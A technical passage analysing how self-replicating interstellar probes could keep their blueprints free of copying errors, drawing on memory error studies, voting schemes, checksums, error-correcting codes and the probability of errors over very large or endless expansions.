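Finnveden's scheme assumes a working civilization that supplies power and replaces old hardware. He warns that error correction can't recover the data on a drive that has lost all its magnetism. A probe between stars has to carry its own power and spares, and its makers might prefer to switch the memory off until the probe arrives. The table applies his raw rate to the genome-sized blueprint on two of the journeys from the previous section, giving the average number of wrong bits on arrival. Where that number is far below 1, it is also the chance that the blueprint contains any error.

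| Protection | Flight of 100 years | Flight of 2 million years |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 6,600 | 130 million |
| Three copies, one vote on arrival | 0.01 | 4 million |
| Five copies, one vote on arrival | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 150,000 |
| Three copies, daily votes | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.006 |
| Five copies, daily votes | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |

Five dormant copies of the probe's instructions would work well on a century-long trip to the next star. They would be useless on a direct flight across the galaxy, where the memory would have to stay powered and keep correcting its errors. Makers who launch every probe from home to limit the number of copying generations would therefore need memory that repairs itself in flight.

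### Refusing to build from a damaged blueprint

A probe can also test its blueprint against a stored checksum before it builds anything. A good formula spreads files evenly over the 2ⁿ possible values of an n-bit checksum, so a randomly corrupted blueprint has about a 2⁻ⁿ chance of matching the stored value. That chance is about one in 4 billion with 32 bits and about 10⁻⁷⁷ with 256 bits. Even 256 bits is a negligible amount of memory compared with 1.2 × 10¹⁰ bits.

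The chance that an error survives both voting and a check is the chance that voting leaves one multiplied by the chance that the check misses it. On the century-long flight, voting among three dormant copies leaves an error in one blueprint in 100. Adding a 32-bit check that works as well as a 32-bit check can lowers μ to about 2 × 10⁻¹². However, one replication in 100 then stops until the probe finds a clean copy, or for good if it has none.

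Adding up the bytes is not a good enough checksum formula, because an error that raises one byte by 1 and another that lowers a second byte by 1 will cancel out. The checksum must also come from the original blueprint. If a parent calculates a new checksum from its own damaged blueprint, the checksum will match the damaged version, and the copy will inherit the error undetected.

The figure of 10⁻⁷⁷ also assumes that the builder makes the comparison and acts on the result. Suppose a fault makes the builder skip the check one time in a trillion. A damaged blueprint then gets through at least that often, however long the checksum is. A 40-bit checksum would already match that failure rate, so the other 216 bits would add almost no protection.

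### Error rates in living cells

Cells also copy first and check afterwards. By the usual textbook figures, the enzyme that copies DNA adds a wrong letter about once in every 10⁵ letters. When a new letter fits badly, the enzyme backs up, cuts it out and replaces it. This proofreading removes about 99 mistakes in 100. Other enzymes later find and fix mismatched pairs, which brings the error rate down to between one in 10⁹ and one in 10¹⁰.

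At these rates, a human cell copying its 6 billion letters makes about 60,000 mistakes per division. About 600 remain after proofreading, and between 0.6 and 6 after mismatch repair. Ellery and Eiben give a higher final rate of about 10⁻⁸ per letter, or 60 mistakes per genome. A human child has about that many new mutations, which build up over many cell divisions.

The cell's checks reduce its errors by a factor of at least 10,000, but a typical division still passes on roughly one change. If probes copied their blueprints no more accurately than this, a survey of the galaxy would produce around 100 billion altered blueprints. Digital copying makes fewer errors before any checks, and Ellery (2024), in *Self-Replicating Probes Are a Reliable Strategy for ETI* (extraterrestrial intelligence), adds that its errors take less energy to repair. A cell has to physically replace a damaged piece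 of DNA, whereas a computer only has to flip a bit.

### Error rates in computer memory

Most records of memory errors come from machines that correct them, so the records omit errors that the correction misses. Bautista-Gomez, Zyulkyarov and colleagues (2016), in *Unprotected Computing*, avoided this problem by monitoring 923 nodes of a prototype supercomputer in Barcelona that had no error correction. For 13 months, whenever a node was idle, a program filled up to 3 gigabytes of its memory with a known pattern and later checked whether the pattern had changed. The researchers excluded one broken node that had produced over 98 per cent of the log entries, and they counted repeated reports of the same fault as one error. That left about 55,000 errors in 12,135 terabyte-hours, or 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day, which is almost exactly the rate Finnveden found on Stack Overflow.

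The agreement is partly luck. One node produced over 50,000 of those errors, and one weak memory cell in each of two other nodes produced over 5,000 more. All the other nodes together had fewer than 30, which is less than 10⁻¹⁴ per bit per day. The average is therefore too high for most of the memory and too low for the worst. If all five copies of Finnveden's petabyte were stored in memory as bad as the worst node's, with a raw error rate of roughly 10⁻⁸ per bit per day, tens of thousands of bits would be wrong after a billion years.

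Google's data centres had a much higher average error rate. The 2024 survey *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* cites the 2009 field study by Schroeder and colleagues, which found 25,000 to 70,000 errors per megabit in a billion hours of operation, or 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ per bit per day. At those rates, five copies of the petabyte would end up with 6 to 140 wrong bits, and seven copies would bring the risk below one in a million.

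*DRAM Errors and Cosmic Rays* (Boixaderas, Bartolome and colleagues, 2024) analysed two years of logs from MareNostrum 3, another Barcelona supercomputer, whose working memory (DRAM) had strong error correction. Its correction scheme, Chipkill, can reconstruct the data even if a whole memory chip of the right type fails. In 2 million terabyte-hours, it corrected 4.5 million errors and failed to correct 71, or about one in 63,000, although the corrected errors can include many from the same faulty cell. The machine detected all 71, so a probe with the same memory could have stopped instead of building from the faulty data. The logs don't include any errors the machine failed to detect.

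| Memory | What the researchers counted | Rate per bit per day |
|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | All recorded errors | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Barcelona prototype, no correction | All errors | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| The same, without the three worst nodes | All errors | Below 10⁻¹⁴ |
| The same, all nodes | Errors of more than two bits in one word | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| MareNostrum 3, Chipkill | Corrected errors | 7 × 10⁻¹² |
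| MareNostrum 3, Chipkill | Detected but uncorrected errors | 10⁻¹⁶ |

A weaker scheme, common in servers, corrects one wrong bit in a word of memory and detects two. *Corrigendum to: A Systematic Study of DDR4 DRAM Faults in the Field* (2024) revises failure rates for a recent generation of memory. In its revised results, between 17 and 23 faults per chip in every billion hours would cause errors that this scheme can't correct. An 18-chip module would have such a fault about every 300 years, a short time for an interstellar probe. The results list no faults that would defeat Chipkill, but the 71 failures at MareNostrum show that the rate isn't zero everywhere.

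All these machines were on Earth, where the atmosphere stops most cosmic rays. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues noticed that errors of several bits were most common around noon and suspected that particles from space caused them. Boixaderas and colleagues looked for a link between errors and neutron counts in the logs of both Barcelona machines and found none. But both machines stood only 100 metres above sea level, so this result is weak evidence about a probe, which would have no atmosphere to shield it. Applying the raw rates in the table to interstellar space would require allowing for the extra radiation.

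### Are undetected errors negligible worldwide?

Wiley used computer memory to argue that engineers can copy information almost perfectly. Each bit is stored as a tiny charge that leaks, Wiley wrote, so the computer has to recharge it thousands of times a second. The world's computers do this an enormous number of times, yet Wiley called the rate of errors that nobody detects or corrects "negligible".

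Ordinary memory recharges each bit about 16 times a second, not thousands, but the comparison still supports Wiley's point about accuracy. At the Barcelona prototype's uncorrected error rate, a bit goes wrong about once in 10¹⁷ recharges. That is at least 10 million times lower than a cell's error rate per letter of DNA copied, even after the cell's repairs.

Data from the Barcelona prototype contradict the claim about the worldwide total. In that machine, 85 errors corrupted more than one bit of the same word. Standard correction would have detected the 76 that affected two bits, but the other nine affected more, and Bautista-Gomez and colleagues concluded that these could have passed unnoticed. Nine such errors in 12,135 terabyte-hours is about one every 1,350 terabyte-hours. A billion devices with 8 gigabytes of memory each hold 8 million terabytes, so at that rate they would have about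 6,000 potentially undetected errors every hour.

Nine events are a small sample, and several came from nodes near overheating ones, so the true figure could be much lower. It could also be higher, since many phones and home computers lack even standard correction. Flipped bits are not negligible, because ordinary users see their effects. Tom's Hardware's *Bit flips cause up to 15 percent of Firefox crashes* reports an estimate by an engineer at Mozilla, Firefox's developer, that flipped bits cause around 15 per cent of the browser's crashes, excluding those from causes such as running out of memory. About half of the crashes from flipped bits came from faulty hardware.

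Wiley's broader argument still holds, because manufacturers of phones and laptops accept such errors to save money, and the makers of a probe could protect a single important file much better. But the case for that protection has to rest on the mathematics of coding and on purpose-built hardware, not on the everyday record of the world's computers.

### Errors reduced to any chosen level

In his 2024 paper, Ellery argues that error-correcting codes can reduce replication errors "to an arbitrary degree" and so keep probes from evolving. He treats descent from parent to offspring as a noisy communications channel, like a radio link to a distant spacecraft, and engineers already know how to get a message through such a channel intact.

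Simple repetition uses more extra bits than necessary. According to a theorem that Finnveden and colleagues also rely on, a long enough message can reach any chosen level of reliability with only a modest fixed proportion of extra bits, as long as the channel is not too noisy. Practical codes come close to this. The Reed–Solomon code that spacecraft use for high-rate data adds 32 check bytes to every 223 bytes of data. The encoder calculates the check bytes from the data, and a decoder can use them to repair up to 16 wrong bytes anywhere in the 255-byte block.

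At a raw error rate of 10⁻⁶ per bit, the chance that a block has 17 or more wrong bytes, too many for the code to correct, is about 3 × 10⁻⁶¹. The genome-sized blueprint fills 6.7 million blocks, so the chance that any of them cannot be corrected is about 2 × 10⁻⁵⁴. The code needs 14 per cent extra memory. Five complete copies with a majority vote would need 400 per cent extra and leave a much higher chance of error, about 10⁻⁷ at the same raw rate.

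Designers can nest one code inside another to lower the error rate further. Spacecraft such as Voyager combine Reed–Solomon with a second code that adds check bits continuously. Ellery also suggests giving extra protection to the most dangerous instructions, such as those that set the number of offspring. He assumes only 23 generations of copying. A line of probes hopping between neighbouring stars would need 20,000. That is less than a thousand times as many, which hardly matters when the error rate is as low as 10⁻⁵⁴.

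Ellery and Eiben are more cautious. They begin their conclusion by saying that evolutionary divergence appears inevitable in a growing population of replicators. One interpretation they consider is that coding has slowed evolution but not stopped it, because errors will eventually appear if the population grows past its limit. Ellery's claim is compatible with this if the makers know N in advance and choose the code accordingly.

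Ellery's claim depends on two assumptions. One is that errors are independent, or at least no more linked than the code allows for. Codes can handle some linked errors. Eight wrong bits in a row may fall within a single byte, which a Reed–Solomon decoder counts as one error, and designers can spread neighbouring bytes across different blocks so that a longer burst damages each block only slightly. But in the Barcelona prototype, over 26,000 errors occurred at the same moment as others in the same node, and one event corrupted 36 bits. *Cerberus* (2026), a design for protecting the latest memory, notes that newer chips increasingly produce clusters of errors, and that lasting faults from manufacture and wear increasingly outnumber temporary ones. A daily vote that restores flipped bits does not repair a stuck cell, which will be wrong again the next day.

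The other assumption is that the checking works as designed. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) points out that the codes that protect data in memory don't cover all the paths that data takes through a processor. Voting circuits can fail as well. Finnveden and colleagues describe a remedy that goes back to a 1952 paper by von Neumann. The system splits a calculation into small steps, carries out each step on several pieces of hardware, and passes the most common answer to the next step. To keep the overall risk constant, the amount of hardware needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. This protects against random faults in the checkers, but not against a design flaw that they all share.

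## The chance that at least one copy goes wrong

At a residual error rate of one in a trillion, a single probe is very unlikely to be a mutant. But settling a galaxy takes about 100 billion probes, and makers who want no mutants need every copy to be right. The chance that at least one copy goes wrong follows from the same reasoning as the chance of an error somewhere in a blueprint of L bits, with replication events in place of bits.

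If the events are independent, all N of them avoid a surviving error with probability (1 − μ)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one in the whole expansion is

1 − (1 − μ)ᴺ

This formula is awkward to use directly. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so it rounds 1 − 10⁻²⁰ to exactly 1 and gives a risk of zero for any N. Fortunately, when μ is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − μ is almost exactly −μ. That makes (1 − μ)ᴺ almost exactly e^(−Nμ), and the chance of at least one surviving error becomes

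1 − e^(−Nμ)

The chance of at least one surviving error now depends only on Nμ, the expected number of such errors. When Nμ is far below 1, the chance is about equal to Nμ, so Nμ = 0.001 means a risk of 0.1 per cent. At Nμ = 1 the risk is 63 per cent, and at 10 it is 99.995 per cent. For the galaxy with an error rate of one in a trillion, Nμ is 0.1 and the risk is just under 10 per cent.

The outcome is uncertain only over a narrow range of Nμ. The risk rises from 1 per cent to 99 per cent as Nμ grows 460-fold, from 0.01 to 4.6. Estimates of N alone span 50 powers of ten, so most combinations of N and μ fall well outside this narrow range, where an error is either almost certain or very unlikely.

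The chance of at least one error can never exceed the expected number of errors, Nμ, so a tiny Nμ means a tiny risk even if errors are not independent. A large Nμ makes an error nearly certain if errors are independent, but not necessarily otherwise. Suppose each of 100 copies has a 1 per cent chance of error. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent. If a single cause ruins either every copy or none, the chance is only 1 per cent, although the expected number of errors is still 1.

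### Where an error is near certain

The table gives Nμ for five of the expansions whose size was estimated earlier from counts of stars and the mass of Mercury.

| Expansion | N | μ = 10⁻¹⁰ | μ = 10⁻²⁰ | μ = 10⁻⁴⁰ | μ = 10⁻⁷⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy, one probe per star | 10¹¹ | 10 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻²⁹ | 10⁻⁶⁶ |
| Galaxy, with replacements for 10 billion years | 10¹⁵ | 10⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻²⁵ | 10⁻⁶² |
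| Reachable universe, one probe per star | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 1 | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻⁵⁷ |
| Galaxy, smallest assemblers | 10⁵² | 10⁴² | 10³² | 10¹² | 10⁻²⁵ |
| Reachable universe, smallest assemblers | 10⁶¹ | 10⁵¹ | 10⁴¹ | 10²¹ | 10⁻¹⁶ |

At μ = 10⁻¹⁰, an error is nearly certain in every row. Even the smallest expansion would have about 10 errors, and its chance of having none is one in 22,000.

If μ is 10⁻²⁰, the chance of at least one error in a single galaxy is one in a billion for the first survey and one in 100,000 if the makers keep replacing worn-out probes. Across the reachable universe, Nμ = 1, so at least one error is more likely than not, but making μ a thousand times smaller would cut the chance to 0.1 per cent.

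At an error rate of 10⁻⁴⁰ per copy, the chance of even one error is tiny in all three expansions of ordinary probes, but the smallest assemblers would produce a trillion errors in one galaxy. The error rate in the last column is roughly the chance that a randomly damaged file matches a 256-bit checksum. At that rate, the chance of any error in 10⁶¹ copies is one in 10 quadrillion.

Some of the designs from the previous section are riskier across a whole galaxy of probes than for a single one. With three dormant copies of the blueprint and a 32-bit check, μ was about 2 × 10⁻¹² on a century-long flight. Across 10¹¹ replications, Nμ is 0.2, so the chance of at least one altered blueprint is nearly one in five. Lengthening the check to 64 bits, which takes four more bytes, reduces that chance to about 5 in 100 billion.

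The Reed–Solomon code had a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵⁴ per blueprint at a raw error rate of 10⁻⁶ per bit. Even if every failure went unnoticed, 10⁵² copies would have only a 2 per cent chance of containing one. 10⁶¹ copies would contain about 20 million failures, so the makers would need to add another check.

### A petabyte at every star

Finnveden's voting scheme would keep one petabyte intact for a billion years with five copies of each bit. Suppose each of 10¹¹ sites in the galaxy stores a petabyte for 10 billion years, with the same daily votes and the same raw error rate of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day. A wrong vote is permanent because the daily reset overwrites the remaining good copies with the wrong value.

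The number of votes is the number of bits multiplied by the number of days:

- A petabyte is 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, so 10¹¹ sites hold 8 × 10²⁶ bits.
- Ten billion years is 3.65 × 10¹² days.
- The product is 2.9 × 10³⁹ votes.

Multiplying this by the chance of a wrong vote gives the expected number of errors. The last column repeats the calculation for 10²⁰ sites, one at every star in the reachable universe.

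| Copies of each bit | Chance that one vote is wrong | Expected errors, 10¹¹ sites | Expected errors, 10²⁰ sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³ = 3.4 × 10⁻³² | 10⁸ | 10¹⁷ |
| Seven | 35 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)⁴ = 1.8 × 10⁻⁴² | 5 × 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁶ |
| Nine | 126 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)⁵ = 9.6 × 10⁻⁵³ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |

Five copies are no longer enough, but seven reduce the risk for the whole galaxy to 0.5 per cent, and nine make it negligible. Each extra pair of copies divides the expected number of errors by nearly 20 billion.

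A genome-sized blueprint is about 670,000 times smaller than a petabyte, so keeping five copies of it at every site would lead to about 150 errors across the galaxy in 10 billion years. With seven copies, the risk of even one error would be less than one in 100 million.

If all the memory had the error rate of the worst node in the Barcelona prototype, about 10⁻⁸ errors per bit per day, nine copies of each petabyte would leave about 37 errors in the galaxy. Eleven copies would reduce the expected number to about one millionth.

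### One line of probes and the whole expansion

With five copies, the 10⁸ errors fall across 10¹¹ sites, so about 999 sites in 1,000 still hold a perfect petabyte at the end. The scheme therefore works well if its makers care about a typical site, but not if they can't tolerate a single error anywhere.

If each copy has a chance μ of introducing an error, a probe d copies removed from the original has a 1 − (1 − μ)ᵈ chance of having inherited at least one, or about dμ when that is small. Across all N copies in the expansion, the expected number of errors is Nμ.

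If μ = 10⁻⁸, N = 10¹¹ and the longest line is 20,000 copies, a probe at the end of that line has only a 0.02 per cent chance of carrying an error, but the expansion as a whole has had about 1,000 errors. A single distant probe would therefore almost certainly have a perfect blueprint even though copying had failed elsewhere.

Depth also determines how many probes inherit each error. If the average probe is 10,000 copies from the first, and the errors do not affect how fast probes replicate, one probe in 10,000 carries an error, so 1,000 original errors end up in 10 million probes. If the makers instead built every probe at home and launched it directly at its star, the same 1,000 errors would affect only 1,000 probes.

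Lines with several errors are much rarer. The chance that one line contains k independent errors is roughly (dμ)ᵏ/k!, where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. At a depth of 10,000, about 500 of the 10¹¹ probes would carry two errors, and probably none would carry three.

Some kinds of failure depend only on the number of generations. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, models probes whose workmanship gets worse with each generation even though the blueprint never changes. In his example, each generation has 5 per cent less function than the one before, and replication stops when only 10 per cent of the original function is left. With stars 5 light years apart, every line of probes ends after 45 generations, 225 light years from home, however many lines are launched.

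Aviation regulators also distinguish between the risk to one machine and the risk to all of them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines several levels of risk for large airliners in *AC 25.1309-1B*, its guidance on system safety. A "remote" failure may happen several times across a number of airplanes of a type, but the FAA does not expect every one of them to suffer it in its lifetime. An "extremely improbable" failure is one the FAA does not expect in the total operating life of all airplanes of the type. Catastrophic failures must be extremely improbable.

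Under the numerical guideline, a failure is "extremely improbable" if its probability is on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. If all the airplanes of one type flew 100 million hours in total, the expected number of such failures would be at most about 0.1. A single airplane that flew 60,000 hours would have a risk of 6 in 100,000.

The FAA applies this limit to each catastrophic failure condition separately. If an aircraft type had 50 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes in that fleet would be five. The makers of a probe likewise have to add up the probabilities of every way an error could get past the checks.

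### How much protection a given risk requires

A designer can work backwards from ε (epsilon), the largest acceptable chance of any surviving error in the whole expansion. The risk is about Nμ when it is small, so μ must be no more than about ε/N. For one probe per star in the galaxy and a total risk of one in a million, μ can be at most about 10⁻¹⁷.

Now suppose, very pessimistically, that every blueprint is damaged when it reaches the final check. A good n-bit check then lets an error through with probability 2⁻ⁿ. To keep this below ε/N, n must be at least

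log₂(N/ε)

The table gives the number of check bits for ε = 10⁻⁶, rounded up. The first row is for the population that Ellery and Eiben plan for their machines on the Moon, about 2 million after 13 generations.

| Expansion | N | Check bits |
|---|---|---|
| Machines on the Moon | 2 × 10⁶ | 41 |
| Galaxy, one probe per star | 10¹¹ | 57 |
| Galaxy, with replacements | 10¹⁵ | 70 |
| Reachable universe, one probe per star | 10²⁰ | 87 |
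| Galaxy, smallest assemblers | 10⁵² | 193 |
| Reachable universe, smallest assemblers | 10⁶¹ | 223 |

Every tenfold increase in N requires only 3.3 more bits. Going from 10¹¹ copies to 10⁶¹ takes 166 more bits, or about 21 bytes. Reducing the accepted risk from one in a million to one in a trillion takes another 20 bits.

Even the smallest replicators could carry a check of this length. Armstrong and Sandberg put the mass of DNA at 1.1 × 10⁻²⁴ kilograms per bit. At that density, 223 bits would weigh less than a ten-thousandth as much as the smallest assembler, but a genome-sized blueprint would weigh over 3,000 times as much as the assembler. This is another reason to treat the last two rows as upper limits.

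The calculation assumes that a damaged blueprint gets only one chance to pass the check in each replication. Freitas and Merkle describe a checksum that works like an activation key. If the key is wrong, construction halts, and the machine may mark itself for disposal or destroy itself. A less strict machine might keep fetching copies until one passed, and each damaged copy would have another chance to match by luck. Allowing 1,000 attempts per replication would require 10 more check bits to offset the added risk.

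The resources needed for other forms of protection also grow with the logarithm of N/ε. Ellery and Eiben note that the resources used for error correction rise linearly while the error rate falls exponentially. In the voting scheme, two more copies compensate for nearly 20 billion times as many opportunities for error.

Von Neumann used the same kind of error budget for unreliable computers in his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics*. He divided the acceptable chance of a wrong final result by the number of basic operations, and designed each operation to meet the resulting limit. He replaced every wire with a bundle carrying the same signal, and treated the signal as "yes" if at least 93 per cent of the wires were active and "no" if at most 7 per cent were.

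One of his examples was a machine with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating every 5 microseconds, that should run for eight hours between errors. It performs 1.4 × 10¹³ operations in that time, so the probability that each one fails can be no more than 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. If the components fail once in 200 operations, achieving that reliability takes bundles of about 14,000 wires. Making the bundles 25 per cent larger would make the machine 1,600 times more reliable.

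His second example was a rough model of the human nervous system running for 10,000 years between serious errors. It must perform about 2 trillion times as many operations as the first machine, but its bundles need to be only twice as large.

The number of extra components grows only logarithmically if two conditions hold. In von Neumann's scheme, the components must fail less than about 1.07 per cent of the time, because above that rate larger bundles can't reduce the risk of malfunction below a fixed level. The method of protection must also use components efficiently. An earlier scheme in the same lectures tripled the number of components for each step in a calculation, so a calculation 160 steps long would multiply the components by about 2 × 10⁷⁶, a number von Neumann put somewhat above the number of electrons in the universe.

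### Whether N or μ comes first

Two statements about errors sound contradictory but are both true:

- For any fixed μ above zero, some N is large enough to make an error nearly certain.
- For any finite N, some μ above zero is small enough to make an error improbable.

The chance that at least one copy goes wrong depends on both the error rate per copy, μ, and the number of copies, N. For any error rate above zero, there is a number of copies, N = 5/μ, that makes the chance 99.3 per cent. For any number of copies, an error rate of μ = 0.001/N makes it 0.1 per cent.

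The strong claim holds for a finite expansion only if some finite number of copies, N, makes an error nearly certain at every error rate μ above zero. No such N exists, because at μ = 0.001/N the chance of at least one error is only about 0.1%. The claim would hold only if there were a minimum error rate above zero that engineers could not get below.

People who argue that mutation is inevitable usually don't give a value for N. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022), a study of probes that prey on other probes, assumes that the process will repeat because mutation "would eventually give rise to new predators". A reader commenting on Centauri Dreams' *Robotic Networks Among the Stars* (2012) likewise calls the copying of instructions "necessarily prone to possible error", without considering how many copies there would be.

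Another commenter in the Centauri Dreams discussion wrote that a checksum makes undetected mutations impossible, then corrected this to "astronomically unlikely". The correction is right, since a risk of 10⁻¹⁶ is not zero. But a nonzero risk does not mean that an error must happen within a particular expansion.

Perry Metzger used a similar argument to predict that natural selection would continue indefinitely. He reasoned that limited resources and competitors that pass on their characteristics always create selection pressure. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky (2007) objected that this reasoning was qualitative and asked how much selection pressure there would be. For copying errors, the equivalent question is how large Nμ is.

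An error that is bound to happen eventually can still take a very long time. At μ = 10⁻⁷⁷, the expected number of errors reaches 1 only after 10⁷⁷ copies. A galaxy with 10¹¹ probes, each replaced every million years, would produce 100,000 copies a year and take 10⁷² years to reach that number.

A designer has to choose μ before launch, when nobody knows exactly how many copies the probes will make. But the designer only needs an upper limit on N, and overestimating it requires few extra check bits. If all 10⁶¹ of the smallest assemblers were rebuilt 20 million times from the same material, N would be 2 × 10⁶⁸. Keeping the total risk at one in a million would then take 247 check bits, so a 256-bit checksum would still be long enough.

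This solution requires some limit on N, however large. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) starts from a case with no limit. If an entity faces the same chance of destruction in every period, however small, its destruction becomes certain as time goes to infinity.

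## Copying without end

If probes never stop copying, N has no upper limit, so the makers cannot set an error budget by dividing ε by N. Two theorems, the Borel–Cantelli lemmas, cover this case. Let μₙ be the chance that the nth copy in the whole expansion introduces an error that survives every check.

- If μ₁ + μ₂ + μ₃ + … adds up to a finite number, then with probability 1 only finitely many copies introduce an error. In symbols, if Σμₙ < ∞, then P(errors occur infinitely often) = 0.
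- If the sum is infinite and the errors are independent, then with probability 1 infinitely many copies introduce an error. In symbols, if Σμₙ = ∞, then P(errors occur infinitely often) = 1.

If the error rates have a finite sum, the chance of any error after the nth copy shrinks towards zero as n grows, because it is at most μₙ₊₁ + μₙ₊₂ + …. If the sum is infinite, it stays infinite however many terms we remove from the front. The chance that every later copy is error-free is then at most e raised to minus the remaining sum, which is zero, so another error follows with probability 1.

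If μ is constant and above zero, the sum is infinite. Endless copying at a fixed error rate therefore guarantees errors, and also viable variants if a fixed share v of the errors is viable. The errors need not be independent, as long as each copy has at least some fixed, nonzero chance of error whatever happened to the earlier ones. A flaw that ruins either every copy or none fails this condition, because after one clean copy the chance of that flaw in later copies is zero.

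### An error rate that keeps falling

An error rate that keeps falling can still fall too slowly to keep the total number of errors finite. If μₙ = 0.001/n, the expected number of errors grows with the logarithm of the number of copies. The expected number reaches 1 only after about 10⁴³⁴ copies, but it has no upper limit, so the second lemma still predicts infinitely many errors.

Dividing by n² is enough. The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … adds up to π²/6, so if

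μₙ = 6ε/(π²n²)

the error chances of all the copies, added together for ever, come to exactly ε. The chance of any error ever occurring cannot exceed that sum. With ε = 10⁻⁶, an endless expansion has at most a one-in-a-million risk of a single surviving error, although no copy has an error rate of zero.

Suppose again that every blueprint is damaged when it reaches the final check. The nth copy then needs a check of at least

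2 log₂ n + log₂(1/ε) + 0.7

bits, which grows by two bits each time the cumulative number of copies doubles. A thriftier schedule divides the copies into batches, each twice as large as the one before, and allows the kth batch a total risk of 6ε/(π²k²). Its check grows by only slightly more than one bit per doubling. Exactly one bit per doubling would be too slow, since it makes μₙ proportional to 1/n. The table uses ε = 10⁻⁶.

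| Copies made so far | Check bits if copying stops there | Endless copying, μₙ falling as 1/n² | Endless copying, batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ | 57 | 94 | 68 |
| 10²⁰ | 87 | 154 | 99 |
| 10⁶¹ | 223 | 426 | 238 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 353 | 686 | 370 |

A probe would have no count of the copies made by others, but it could use a clock to put an upper limit on the total. Sandberg and Armstrong point out that backups can multiply no faster than the cube of time, because light speed confines them to a growing sphere. If each site also replaces its probe at a steady pace, the cumulative total can grow no faster than the fourth power of time. Adding eight check bits each time the age of the expansion doubles would therefore keep up with the 1/n² schedule.

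The probe would have to calculate each longer checksum from a blueprint that had just passed the old check. If a damaged blueprint passed that check, it would receive a valid new checksum, so the makers must count each lengthening as another chance for error.

### Backups that outlast every disaster

Sandberg and Armstrong use growing protection against a different danger, the destruction of every copy. They imagine an entity that keeps backups in separate places. In each period, every backup has the same independent chance, q, of disappearing. They write this chance as μ, which here already stands for the chance of a surviving error. Copies of the survivors quickly replace the lost backups.

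The entity dies only if all its backups disappear in the same period. With B(t) backups in period t, that has probability q^B(t), so the chance of surviving for ever is

P = (1 − q^B(1)) × (1 − q^B(2)) × (1 − q^B(3)) × …

If the number of backups stays fixed, every factor is the same number below 1, so P is zero. As long as no factor is zero, P is above zero when the sum q^B(1) + q^B(2) + q^B(3) + … is finite. Adding one backup per period is more than enough, because the sum is then q + q² + q³ + …, which is finite for any q below 1.

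Much slower growth also works. Let B(t) = logₐ t, so that the entity adds a backup each time its age multiplies by a. Then

q^(logₐ t) = t^(logₐ q)

If a lies between 1 and 1/q, the exponent logₐ q is below −1. The area under the curve of t to that power is finite, so the sum is also finite. If a is 1/q or more, the exponent is −1 or higher and the sum is infinite. The formula gives no backups at t = 1, so the entity has to start with at least one, but adding a fixed number of backups does not affect the proof.

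For example, suppose each backup has a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each year. The base a must then be below 100. An entity that starts with three backups and adds one for every tenfold increase in its age has a total risk of about 1 in 100,000 over all future time, nearly all of it in the first nine years. After 10 billion years it would have only 13 backups.

The risk to each backup may also fall by itself over time. Sandberg and Armstrong show that a single copy has some chance of lasting forever if the risk falls faster than 1/t. If it falls exactly as 1/t, one backup is enough.

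### From survival to accuracy

This theorem concerns survival, and the paper does not apply it to copying errors. Extending it to them is an inference that needs care, because the scheme replaces lost backups endlessly, and each new copy made to guard against loss could itself be corrupted.

The two dangers also differ in how many good copies recovery requires. One surviving backup is enough to restore the rest, but one correct blueprint among several corrupted ones is little use to a probe that cannot tell which is correct. A probe that relies on voting needs most of its copies to be correct, and makers who want no mutants need that majority at every site.

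The mathematics still carries over, with a stricter limit on the base. Zhou, Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in *Information contraction in noisy binary neural networks and its implications*, analyse a memory that stores one bit in n unreliable cells and regularly resets them all to the majority value. If each cell flips with probability p between resets, the chance of a wrong majority is at most

(4p(1 − p))^(n/2)

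Substituting n = logₐ t again gives a power of t, and the sum is finite if a is below 1/√(4p(1 − p)), which is about 5 when p is 1 per cent. The memory must therefore add a copy each time t grows roughly fivefold, whereas protecting against loss at the same rate requires a new copy each time t grows by a factor of just under 100.

Zhou and colleagues also prove that no other correction rule can do much better. At p = 1 per cent, each extra cell multiplies the lifetime of the stored bit by about 5 under majority voting and by no more than about 25 under any rule. Logarithmic growth in the number of copies is therefore both sufficient and necessary. For a whole expansion, t has to include every vote at every site, but this adds few copies because the total number of votes grows only as a power of time.

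As in von Neumann's design for unreliable computers, the parts can keep failing at the same rate while the residual error rate falls. Gács (2023), in *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom*, describes an extreme case using a cellular automaton, a grid of simple cells in which each cell repeatedly updates based on its neighbours. Under Toom's rule, each cell takes the majority value among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. Patches of wrong cells then shrink at a steady speed, even if all the faults push in the same direction.

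On an infinite grid, this rule preserves a bit for ever even if every cell keeps failing at a constant rate. Simulations suggest that rate can be as high as 6 per cent. A finite grid always loses the bit eventually, because a long enough series of unlucky failures can turn any pattern into any other. But a calculation with S cells and T steps needs to repeat each symbol only about (log ST)² times to finish reliably.

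### The energy to keep correcting

Unlimited redundancy takes unlimited memory, and so unlimited matter. If the expansion of space keeps accelerating, probes can reach only a finite amount of matter. Redundancy would then be limited, and if noise stayed constant, μ could not fall below some fixed value above zero. By the second lemma, errors would again be certain if copying could still go on for ever.

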